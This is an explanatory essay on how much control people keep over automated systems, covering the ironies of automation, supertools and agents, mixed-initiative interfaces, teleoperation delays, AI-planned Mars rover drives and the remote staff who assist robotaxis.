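There is some evidence that patients benefit from having some control over their pain relief. *Acute Pain Management*, an evidence review from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists, cites a pooled analysis of ten trials with 666 heart-surgery patients. Patient-controlled relief was no better than nurse-controlled relief at 24 hours, but it was significantly better at 48 hours. The review suggests that nurses are likely to be more attentive during the first day. If so, patient control may help most when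 nobody is there to respond quickly. The trials compared patient control with nurses, not with an automatic dispenser, so they can't settle which division of control is best.

### Ironies at the automated end

Engineers often automate a process but keep a person there in case something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this can work badly in industrial plants and on flight decks. She pointed out that designers may try to eliminate the operator because they consider the operator unreliable, yet still leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate.

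One task left to the operator is monitoring the machine. Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

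The operator's other task is to take over control. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have lost this skill. They may also know too little about the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. The operator then needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

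She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz apply her warnings to AI assistants. They add that it sometimes makes more sense for the computer to monitor the person, as a spelling checker does.

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the stall-prevention software in the 737 MAX crashes. In his account, MCAS depended on one sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The designers believed that the system could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual and did not have pilots trained to switch to manual override.

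Bainbridge worried that operators would lose their skill and knowledge through lack of use. The 737 MAX pilots never had the chance to acquire the relevant knowledge, and ordinary flying practice would not have supplied it. Better information for the pilots would have moved the aircraft upwards on Shneiderman's map, towards more human control. A second sensor might have prevented the false readings from taking effect, but it would not have changed the aircraft's position on the map, because neither axis measures reliability.

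### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test whether the pattern Bainbridge described held generally. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it automated one of the four functions to a higher level, or if it extended automation to a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing information.

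They ranked the results within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. A tau of +1 would mean that a higher degree of automation always went with a higher score on the measure, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
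| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while it worked but made people perform worse when it suddenly stopped. The researchers compared this to trees, which fall farther the taller they are. The evidence was strong for the first effect (p < 0.001) and reasonably clear for the second (p = 0.03). The evidence on situation awareness was weaker, with five experiments finding a loss, four finding no effect and two finding an improvement. The reduction in workload just missed statistical significance.

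The effect seemed much stronger when the automation went beyond analyzing information and began to choose the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down. Only two of the six contributed a figure for performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, if the operator may have to take over, a sensible starting point for engineers is to automate the analysis heavily and leave the operator at least some of the choices, as with the drone that rates high, high, low, high.

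These correlations measure how consistently the rankings agreed, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34 per cent. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable. Findings on cars are also inconsistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found poorer mental workload under partial automation than in manual driving, while others found about the same level.

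The results do not refute Shneiderman, because the experiments varied how much the machine did without separately varying how well people could steer it or undo its actions. Onnasch and her colleagues found no effect of display type on the trade-off, but they had too few experiments to rule one out. Their analysis shows what tends to happen when engineers add automation, while Shneiderman's claim is about what good engineers could achieve. To test that claim, researchers would have to keep the automation the same, give some operators better controls and displays, and then make the automation fail.

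### Whether the axes can be measured

Nobody could run that test properly without a measure of control. Shneiderman acknowledged in 2020 that researchers still had to develop objective measures of both control and automation. Without them, people place systems on the map by judgement, which can differ widely. Tong rates a word processor with a spelling checker as low in both automation and control, while Shneiderman's slides list spelling correction among the supertools, which are high in both.

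The elevator is just as puzzling. Its passengers can choose a floor, but not the elevator's speed or the order of its stops. They have a lot of control if that means getting to the right floor, and very little if it means running the elevator. Automation is also hard to score, because the two drones with different ratings cannot be ordered from left to right unless someone decides how much each of the four functions should count. Onnasch and her colleagues could rank their experiments only because none of the experiments made that kind of comparison.

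Whether the two axes are independent depends on which decision is being considered. For any single decision, the trade-off in Sheridan and Verplank's list largely holds. If the camera sets the aperture, the photographer does not, except by overriding it. But automating a small decision can give someone more control over a larger one. A photographer who no longer has to think about the aperture may get closer to the picture they want.

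Shneiderman is therefore right that automation and human control can both be high, if control means control over the result. But the two may not vary independently in practice. The 18 experiments give some reason to expect that engineers who add automation without taking special care will leave people less able to step in. For an actual design, a list of decisions would be more informative than a point on the map. The engineers could write down who makes each decision, who can stop it and who can reverse it.

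### Processes too fast to follow

Bainbridge saw that a computer undermines human monitoring when it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If they need to check the details, the computer must work at a pace and by methods they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilize a market before any trader reacts, which would make the traders' authority meaningless.

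People can still control a fast process beforehand, by setting limits that the machine enforces. The morphine pump works this way, and its limits would work equally well if the doses were a thousandth of a second apart. A trading firm could similarly cap how much its software may lose before it stops. People can sometimes also repair the damage afterwards. Shneiderman notes that high-frequency trading has caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but that market managers can often put things right if they have adequate trade logs.

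Neither the driver nor the manufacturer can undo an airbag's deployment, so people can control it only through design and testing. Bainbridge took the same view of failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurized-water nuclear reactor. She thought engineers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and should not build the plant if they cannot do so and a failure would be unacceptable.

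## The supertool: powerful automation under direct control

Most automated tasks give a person more time to react than an airbag does, and Shneiderman intends the supertool for those tasks. In a June 2022 note to his online discussion group, he discussed the idea with Mica Endsley, who defends the teammate metaphor. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) quotes the working rule from their exchange: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". The user sees what the machine could do, chooses an action and starts it, then watches and adjusts while the machine carries it out.

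The rule builds on direct manipulation, Shneiderman's 1982 term for interaction through visible objects and quick, small, reversible actions whose effects appear at once. Someone who drags a file into a folder sees it move and can drag it out again. Someone typing commands has to remember the file's name and the right command, and may not notice a mistake until later. Users carry out direct manipulation themselves, whereas a supertool does much of the work for them, so they also need to see what it is about to do and how far it has got.

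### One photograph, from preview to undo

Shneiderman's 2020 paper on his two-axis map describes how this works in a phone camera. Before the photographer presses the button, the screen shows the picture the camera's automatic settings would produce, and updates smoothly as the photographer moves or zooms. Checking the preview takes almost no effort because the photographer has to look at the scene anyway.

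Suppose the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it. The photographer can see the mistake and touch the person's face on the screen to correct it. They can also switch the flash on or off, or leave that choice to the camera. After taking the picture, they can crop it, change the brightness and contrast, and remove red-eye.

Phone users can undo a crop if the phone has kept the original, but if they didn't notice that the person in the photo was out of focus, the brightness slider won't make that person sharp. They also can't recover a smile that ended before they pressed the button. The preview may not exactly match the final photo, because many phones combine several exposures after they press the button.

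Taking a photograph lasts a fraction of a second, so there is hardly any execution to manage. A route planner fits the rule better. It shows routes on a map with their expected times, and the driver picks one. During the drive it may propose a faster road, which the driver can refuse. The driver can also cancel the route at any time, although that doesn't undo the distance already driven.

Two of the six design principles in Shneiderman's paper are meant for longer tasks like this: progress indicators and completion reports. The other four are consistency, continuous display of the relevant objects and actions, feedback on every action, and actions that are quick, small and reversible. An elevator follows most of these principles. The button lights up when someone presses it, a display shows which floor the elevator has reached, and a tone announces its arrival.

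### Four thousand items on a screen

Shneiderman thinks most screens show too little. In 1997 he complained that designers typically offered 40 icons in two or three windows, although people could find their way around 4,000 or more items on an orderly screen. His example was FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, with the year along the bottom and popularity up the side. The user dragged a slider to remove films that were too long, or pressed a button to keep only dramas. The display responded within 100 milliseconds. When fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared, and clicking on one brought up its details.

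A later version plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by their age and the number of days officials had taken to decide on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken much longer. The plot also showed some odd yellow lines, which the researchers at first thought were a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found that the cases in them all came from a drug raid, with the same charge of possessing narcotics in one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a picture.

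Shneiderman's 2021 slides include FinViz, a website that draws the stock market as a map of rectangles. Each rectangle is a company, sized by its value and coloured by the change in its share price. An investor can spot one falling company in a rising industry without having thought to search for it.

The Bloomberg Terminal, his main professional example of a supertool, serves people who watch markets all day. A trader can keep prices, charts and news open in several windows and choose which events the software monitors, such as a share reaching a certain price. To see a company's price history, the trader types its code, presses a key for the type of security, types "GP" and presses "GO". This is very close to the command language that direct manipulation was supposed to replace. Professionals who use the same functions every day have good reason to learn the codes, so a supertool evidently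 doesn't need graphical controls for every function.

A preview lets the user catch a mistake before it happens. Shneiderman also asks for logs, which help investigators find out why nobody caught a mistake in time.

### Shneiderman and Maes

Pattie Maes thought that better displays would not be enough and that users would at some point have to delegate. In the 1997 debates, published as edited excerpts in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), she argued that computers had changed since designers invented the usual screen of files and folders. Users had once put every file in its place themselves, but the Web was vast, disorderly and always changing. New users also had little training and more to keep track of.

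Besides acting unasked, her software agents kept running while the user did something else and adapted as the user's interests changed. One of them, Letizia, looked ahead through the links on a web page for anything the user might like. Another system, Kasbah, let people create agents to buy and sell second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album within two months, starting at $12 and accepting no less than $9. The student didn't preview the final deal but had set its limits, much as a clinician sets the limits on a morphine pump.

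Maes also pointed out that people don't want to do some tasks even with a perfect interface. If her car had a perfect interface for engine repair, she still wouldn't repair the engine herself. She accepted that this meant giving up control over the details and never learning about cars, because she wanted to learn about other things.

Shneiderman's main worry was that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer when programmers or operators were at fault. He also thought this talk led designers to neglect the interface, and complained that the organizers of a conference on agents had refused to include supervision of agents as a topic. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but didn't see why the problem was any different for other software.

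They moved closer together on other points. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user, provided the adaptation is hidden and the interface stays predictable. For example, a driver presses the accelerator and the car goes, while algorithms adjust the engine to the temperature. Maes said that agents complemented direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. She suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder that would highlight films the user might like. The result would be a supertool by Shneiderman's later definition if the user could ignore the highlights or turn them off.

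An autofocus camera illustrated their remaining disagreement. Maes suggested that Shneiderman's camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat took photographs with it during that debate, and most came out blurred. He didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it without knowing how, and possibly the manufacturer for providing too little feedback. The phone camera's preview and touch focus deal with this problem without making the camera less automatic.

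Maes observed that she and Shneiderman had been studying different problems. His users were mostly professionals with well-organized data, while hers might spend a few hours a week on the Web. Her agents' mistakes also mattered less, since a poor suggestion for a web page did little harm. Some of Shneiderman's forecasts now look wrong. He declared that natural-language conversation had not succeeded and that human-like interfaces were not the future of computing, but more than a billion people now use AI, much of it through chat. With so many people using AI, his demand that users be able to see and supervise what an agent is doing has become more pressing.

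### When to act, when to ask and when to wait

Two years later, Eric Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Several of his twelve principles concern when the software should act. It should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, choose a moment when the user is not absorbed in something else, and ask the user a question when the answer is worth the interruption. Others protect the user's control, for instance by making it easy to start the service, stop it and correct its results.

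Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If the message was too vague to identify a day, LookOut showed the whole week instead of choosing a day.

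To choose among the three, LookOut compared their expected utilities, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the outcomes have these values for a busy user:

| LookOut's action | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants to schedule, opening the calendar has an expected utility of 1.0*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), and the other two rows work the same way. For any two options, let *b* be what the more active one gains when the user wants to schedule, and *c* what it loses when the user doesn't. The options are equally good when

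*p* = *c*/(*b* + *c*).

LookOut should therefore do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.2, open the calendar when it is above 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8, and ask in between. If the user has nothing urgent to do, an unwanted calendar might be worth 0.6 instead of 0.1. LookOut should then open the calendar on weaker evidence, at any probability above 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

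Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. They could also switch to a manual mode, in which LookOut acted only when they clicked its icon. Holding the cursor over the icon showed a summary of what LookOut would do, which is a preview in Shneiderman's sense.

In its automatic modes, LookOut was harder to predict. It kept learning from the user's behaviour, so it might ask about a message one month and open the calendar for a similar one the next. Shneiderman accepted adaptation only where it did not interfere with prediction, and LookOut's learning could interfere. The harm was small, however, because the user still had to save the appointment. Horvitz also wanted LookOut to have the manners of "an intuitive, courteous butler", and in one mode it spoke through an animated character, so a program can evidently combine a human role with a supertool's controls.

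The disagreement over direct manipulation and delegation continues. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026), which applies Horvitz's principles to software for learning from video and audio, calls the tension between the two central to the design of AI interfaces.

### Suggestions the user can edit

Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, places the AI's suggestions inside the work the user is already doing. His talk *Agency+Automation* (2018) describes a four-step loop in Wrangler, a program for cleaning data tables. The user interacts with the data, the software predicts what they want, it previews the result, and the user picks.

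Suppose a column contains entries such as "Reported crime in Alabama", and the user wants only the names of the states. The user highlights "Alabama" in one row. Wrangler could infer a rule that extracts whatever follows "in", or one that extracts characters 19 to 25. Both rules work for Alabama, but a preview of the second would show "Califor" in the row for California. The user picks the first rule, and Wrangler adds it to a script that the user can rerun on next year's data.

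Heer applied the same approach to charts and translation. Analysts exploring data tend to fixate on particular relationships and overlook errors, so his program Voyager suggests charts they might not have thought of and still lets them build their own. One of his slides has the phrases "Violent Infants!" and "Marauding Centenarians!", which presumably refer to wrong ages in the data that an analyst who never plotted age would miss.

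Matuschak, who keeps public notes on software design, identifies shared representations as the key principle in Heer's work. The person and the machine both produce the same kind of object, such as a step in a script, a chart or a sentence, so the person can edit the machine's suggestions as they would their own work, and the machine can interpret the edits. The appointments in Horvitz's system already worked this way. A chatbot that returns a finished table without the steps that produced it gives the user much less to correct.

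### Whether the controls save time

Previews and sliders take time and attention. Maes joked that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes and have an agent suggest a film, "rather than using 4,000 sliders". But delegation takes attention too, because the user has to explain what they want and check the result. Cohoon (2026) interviewed researchers and technologists about their use of AI and found that people grew tired of revising their prompts. One said it sometimes seemed easier to do the job directly than to go back and forth.

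In 2024 Damien Masson and three colleagues compared direct controls with chat in an experiment. They built DirectGPT, a layer on top of ChatGPT that keeps the text, code or drawing in view. Users can point to the part they want to change, reuse earlier prompts as buttons on a toolbar, and undo the result. The software turns these actions into prompts for the model. Participants edited text, code and vector images 50 per cent faster with DirectGPT than with ordinary ChatGPT. They also used 50 per cent fewer prompts, and their prompts were 72 per cent shorter.

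This is good evidence that direct controls can save effort even when a language model does the work. The tasks suited these controls, though, because the participants were editing something they could point to. A person who wants a first draft has nothing to point to yet. Models have also improved a great deal since then, and direct controls would save less time with a model that needs fewer corrections.

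Sometimes the more controllable interface is slower but gives a better result. In another experiment from 2014, Spence Green, Heer and colleagues had professional translators either correct a complete machine translation or write their own with suggestions from the machine. Correcting was faster, but the translations were worse. A news agency might reasonably choose the faster method, while a publisher of novels might choose the slower one.

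People may care about more than speed and quality. *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art* reports an experiment on people making pictures with AI and concludes that taking away meaningful choices may reduce their sense of agency. It recommends side-by-side comparison, version histories and reversible selection, but does not identify one best level of automation.

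A preview is most useful when the user can judge it at a glance, as with a photograph or a column of states. It helps less with a 200-page report, which the user has to read to judge.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An undo command can restore a deleted paragraph, but it can't take back a message that somebody has read. A trader who buys the wrong shares can sell them, possibly at a loss, but can't undo the purchase.

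Designers can sometimes create a chance to undo by delaying the action. Email programs that offer to "unsend" a message often wait several seconds before sending it. Designers can also block dangerous inputs. Shneiderman recommends range checks, which would reject an order for a million shares if the trader's limit is ten thousand. Where neither is possible, users must rely mainly on the preview to catch mistakes, so it needs to be accurate and they need time to read it.

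This reply does not cover actions that are both irreversible and urgent, as Shneiderman accepts for airbags. The supertool is therefore designed for tasks that leave people some time to spare, or whose mistakes they can repair.

### Harder work than photography

McCarthy reports that critics also find the usual examples too simple. They complain that designers can learn little from digital cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots about complex mental work that involves many tasks at once, which is the kind of work the teammate metaphor is meant for.

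The complaint is unfair in the case of surgery, and the Maryland records and the Bloomberg Terminal also help people make difficult judgements. But in nearly all these examples one person directs one system and does most of the difficult thinking. A rescue coordinator with thirty drones in the air could not preview every turn each drone makes. The coordinator could preview a plan for the whole search, choose it and then deal with exceptions, which follows the same rule at a larger scale. It is harder to say whether this would work when the drones have to keep changing the plan, and the example of cameras does not help answer that.

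### Tools that influence their users

Advait Sarkar, another defender of the tool metaphor whom McCarthy quotes, points out that nobody talks about "carpenter-hammer collaboration". But AI can suggest how to do a task, which a hammer can't. Critics of the tool metaphor argue that it often leaves out how AI affects its users' thinking.

Autocompletion, which Shneiderman's slides list among the supertools, can influence users even when they control every word. The user sees each suggestion first, accepts it with one key and can delete it afterwards. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

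Shneiderman recognizes this danger. He warns in his 2020 paper that malicious actors can use recommender systems to change election outcomes and reshape attitudes to vaccines, and he expects better user control to limit the damage. Whether it does depends on what the user can see. FilmFinder began with every film on the screen, so users knew what they were removing. A program that offers three suggestions lets its user choose among them but doesn't show the ones it left out.

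## The tele-bot: acting at a distance

The operator of a tele-bot can also judge only what appears on the screen. Someone searching a hillside through a drone's camera sees only the part in frame, and sees it after a slight delay.

The operator and the drone form a loop. When the operator pushes a stick to the left, a radio link carries the command to the drone, whose software sets the speed of each motor. As the drone moves, its camera, GPS receiver and battery gauge take new readings, which the link carries back to a screen. The operator uses them to choose the next command. A problem anywhere in the loop affects the rest of it. For instance, if the picture is half a second old, the operator may correct a drift that has already stopped, and so start a new one.

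The design determines how much of this work the operator does. Under direct remote control, the drone copies the stick movements as they happen. Under shared control, the operator and the software jointly shape each movement, as when the operator pushes the drone forward and the software slows it as it nears a cliff. Under supervisory control, the operator might send a command only once every ten minutes, such as to photograph a strip of hillside, while the drone uses its sensor readings to adjust its motors more often.

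### Small movements and long delays

The da Vinci surgical robot is close to direct remote control. At the console, the surgeon sees a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the body and moves two hand controls. The robot follows almost at once but makes the movements smaller, so at a three-to-one setting a hand movement of three centimetres moves the instrument by one. It also filters out tremor, the fine shaking that even steady hands have. The scaling and filtering work the same way every time, so the surgeon can learn what a given hand movement will do.

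Surgeons can tolerate some delay. In 2001 a team in New York used a robot called ZEUS to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a total delay of about 155 milliseconds. Even a shorter delay can be too long for catching a ball. In one experiment, a person in Pontedera, Italy, tried to catch balls with a robot arm in Stockholm. The average round-trip delay was only 50 milliseconds, but the person caught one ball. On most of the misses, the arm reached the right place too late.

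With delays of a second or more, people change how they work. In the early 1960s Thomas Sheridan, who later helped write the ten-level list, and William Ferrell asked people to grasp a small block with a remote-controlled device whose response was delayed by 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, then tested simple and complex tasks and found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a short movement and waited to see its result before making the next one. An operator who keeps moving instead is relying on an outdated view of the device.

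Move-and-wait makes the time a task takes fairly easy to predict. Roughly,

*T* = *T*₀ + *N*(*d* + *r*),

where *T*₀ is the time the task takes without delay, *N* is the number of waits, *d* is the delay and *r* is the operator's reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. Suppose that picking up a block normally takes 5 seconds and that the operator has to stop and look four times. With a 1-second delay, the task takes 5 + 4 × 1.2 = 9.8 seconds. With a 3.2-second delay it takes 5 + 4 × 3.4 = 18.6 seconds.

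Feedback delay impairs precise movements most because they need more corrections. In a later experiment with three people, a delay of 3.5 seconds increased the share of time they spent on the final positioning of the object.

Engineers often cannot shorten the delay, but they can reduce how many times the operator has to wait. If the arm can find and grasp the block after a single command, the operator waits once, and the task takes about 5 + 3.4 = 8.4 seconds even with the longest delay. This is the practical reason for moving functions to the remote machine. The operator gives up control of individual finger movements, which the delay had already made difficult.

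### Driving on Mars

For a Mars rover, the signal delay rules out joystick control. At the average distance of 225 million kilometres, a signal from Earth takes about 12.5 minutes to arrive. In December 2025 Mars was near the far side of the Sun, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the delay as about twenty minutes. With a round trip of 40 minutes, an operator who had to stop and look four times would spend 2 hours and 40 minutes waiting.

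NASA's planners therefore send the rover a route. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the laboratory that operates the rovers, explains that planners study the terrain and the rover's condition, then sketch a path using waypoints, fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, and Perseverance can choose its own way around rocks between them. Vandi Verma and colleagues at JPL reported in 2023 that Perseverance had used its automatic navigation to assess 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. By late 2025, JPL put the share for its whole journey at more than 90 per cent. Opportunity, an earlier rover, had used automatic navigation for 2.4 kilometres in 14 years.

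In a 1992 book, Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning a task, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. On Mars, the planners do the planning and teaching before the drive and almost everything else after it. Nobody on Earth can stop a rover that is about to hit a rock, so the rover must be able to stop itself. Afterwards, the planners study a display that partly replays the drive. As JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes, it shows the paths the rover evaluated and why it chose one over the others, which helps the planners decide how much to leave to the rover next time.

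On 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL automated some of the planners' work. Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

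Although these drives changed who planned the route, JPL's engineers were still responsible for it because they checked and sent the commands. The rover's own role stayed the same. The two successful drives show that the method can work, but JPL does not compare the routes with ones that people planned over the same ground. Verma expects such tools to make drives of a kilometre or more possible with less work for the operators.

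### Remote drivers and remote advisers

Companies that run driverless cars also employ remote staff. The Norwegian news article *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (Tu.no, 2026) describes today's self-driving cars as a kind of remote-controlled taxi, with "invisible" drivers in distant control rooms who look after many cars at once, though most of the American companies would object to calling these staff "drivers".

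In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. At Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, the car's software sends a request to remote staff when a situation is ambiguous. The next free agent with the right training looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds. The software can reject the suggestion, and in one case a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent then returns to a general pool and may next help a car in another city. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the software resolves most of its requests before an agent answers.

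Other companies describe much the same arrangement but do not use the same metaphor. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the specialists who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents do not continuously watch any vehicle.

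Tesla does let its remote staff drive. Tesla's letter calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An operator can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less, and cannot then go faster than 10. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that followed:

| Date | What the remote operator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
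| July 2025 | A metal fence, after driving up a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the cars in the first two crashes had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Companies don't file crash reports about remote interventions that go well, so Electrek's remark that every intervention in a crash report ended in a collision doesn't show how safe remote driving is. Tesla doesn't publish the number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they end in a collision.

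The speed limit makes sense given the delay. Signals typically take 150 milliseconds each way between Waymo's cars and its American centres. At that delay, a remote driver's response reaches the car at least 300 milliseconds, plus the driver's reaction time, after the camera recorded the reason for it. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and 4 metres at 30. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. About half of Waymo's remote workforce is abroad, where the median delay is 250 milliseconds each way.

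Delay matters less for advice because the car's software keeps driving while it waits, and can check the advice against what the sensors detect. Wrong advice can still cause trouble. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less basis for checking advice it requested because it was unsure what to do.

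A robotaxi whose remote staff can only give advice doesn't fit Shneiderman's idea of a tele-bot very well. In his account, the operator directs the device and can take over, whereas Waymo's agents wait for a request and the software may not follow their suggestions. Tesla's cars fit better, at least during the few minutes when someone is steering them remotely at walking pace.

### How many machines one person can handle

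A company saves little on staff if each machine needs its own operator. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed an estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out:

FO = NT/IT + 1.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably when left alone, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. If a search drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one operator can handle NT/IT + 1 = 10/2 + 1 = 6 drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to attend to five others before it needs attention again.

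Those six drones keep the operator busy for every minute of the shift. The formula also leaves out the time the operator needs to work out what a drone has been doing since they last looked at it. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, later added waiting time to the formula with several colleagues, which gives

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each intervention involves one extra minute of waiting, the operator can handle 10/3 + 1 = 4.3 drones, or four in practice.

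A more serious problem is that both formulas use averages, and in effect assume that the machines need help one at a time. If the wind rises and all six drones need help at once, the last one waits 10 minutes before the operator looks at it, even if the averages are accurate over the month.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If every vehicle were on the road and each request took an agent 30 seconds, then by the first formula each vehicle would have to drive for at least 42 × 0.5 = 21 minutes between requests. The true figures are unknown because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's vehicles drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent spends on duty.

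Waymo's cars all needed help at once on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes to ask an agent for confirmation first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in requests led to a backlog and added to the congestion.

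The city's account is harsher. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

More agents would have shortened the queue but might not have cleared the streets. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford, observed that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Somebody may have had to move certain cars before others could leave, which is difficult if each agent handles one car's request at a time. A control room also needs a map of the whole fleet and somebody with the authority to decide which car moves first.

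Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they ask for confirmation less often, which increases the neglect time in the formula. The company also told the city that it had introduced a form of triage for urgent problems. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the number of robotaxis might have helped most in San Francisco, if Waymo had done it before the cars got stuck. Cummings, interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), took the outage as evidence that regulators need to set rules for remote operation.

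### What the control room misses

Drone pilots sometimes compare their view to looking through a drinking straw. A person standing on a road sees nearly half the horizon, hears traffic behind them and can quickly turn their head. A remote operator sees only through the cameras the designers fitted, and can't feel a wheel begin to slip. Going slowly doesn't make up for what the operator can't see, since Tesla's operator in Houston hit a stump while steering at 2 miles an hour.

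Extra cameras help, but they also give the operator more to watch. Zoox shows its staff what the car's sensors detect and the software's planned next move, so they can spot a bad decision before the car acts on it. With video alone, they would see it only once the car began to move.

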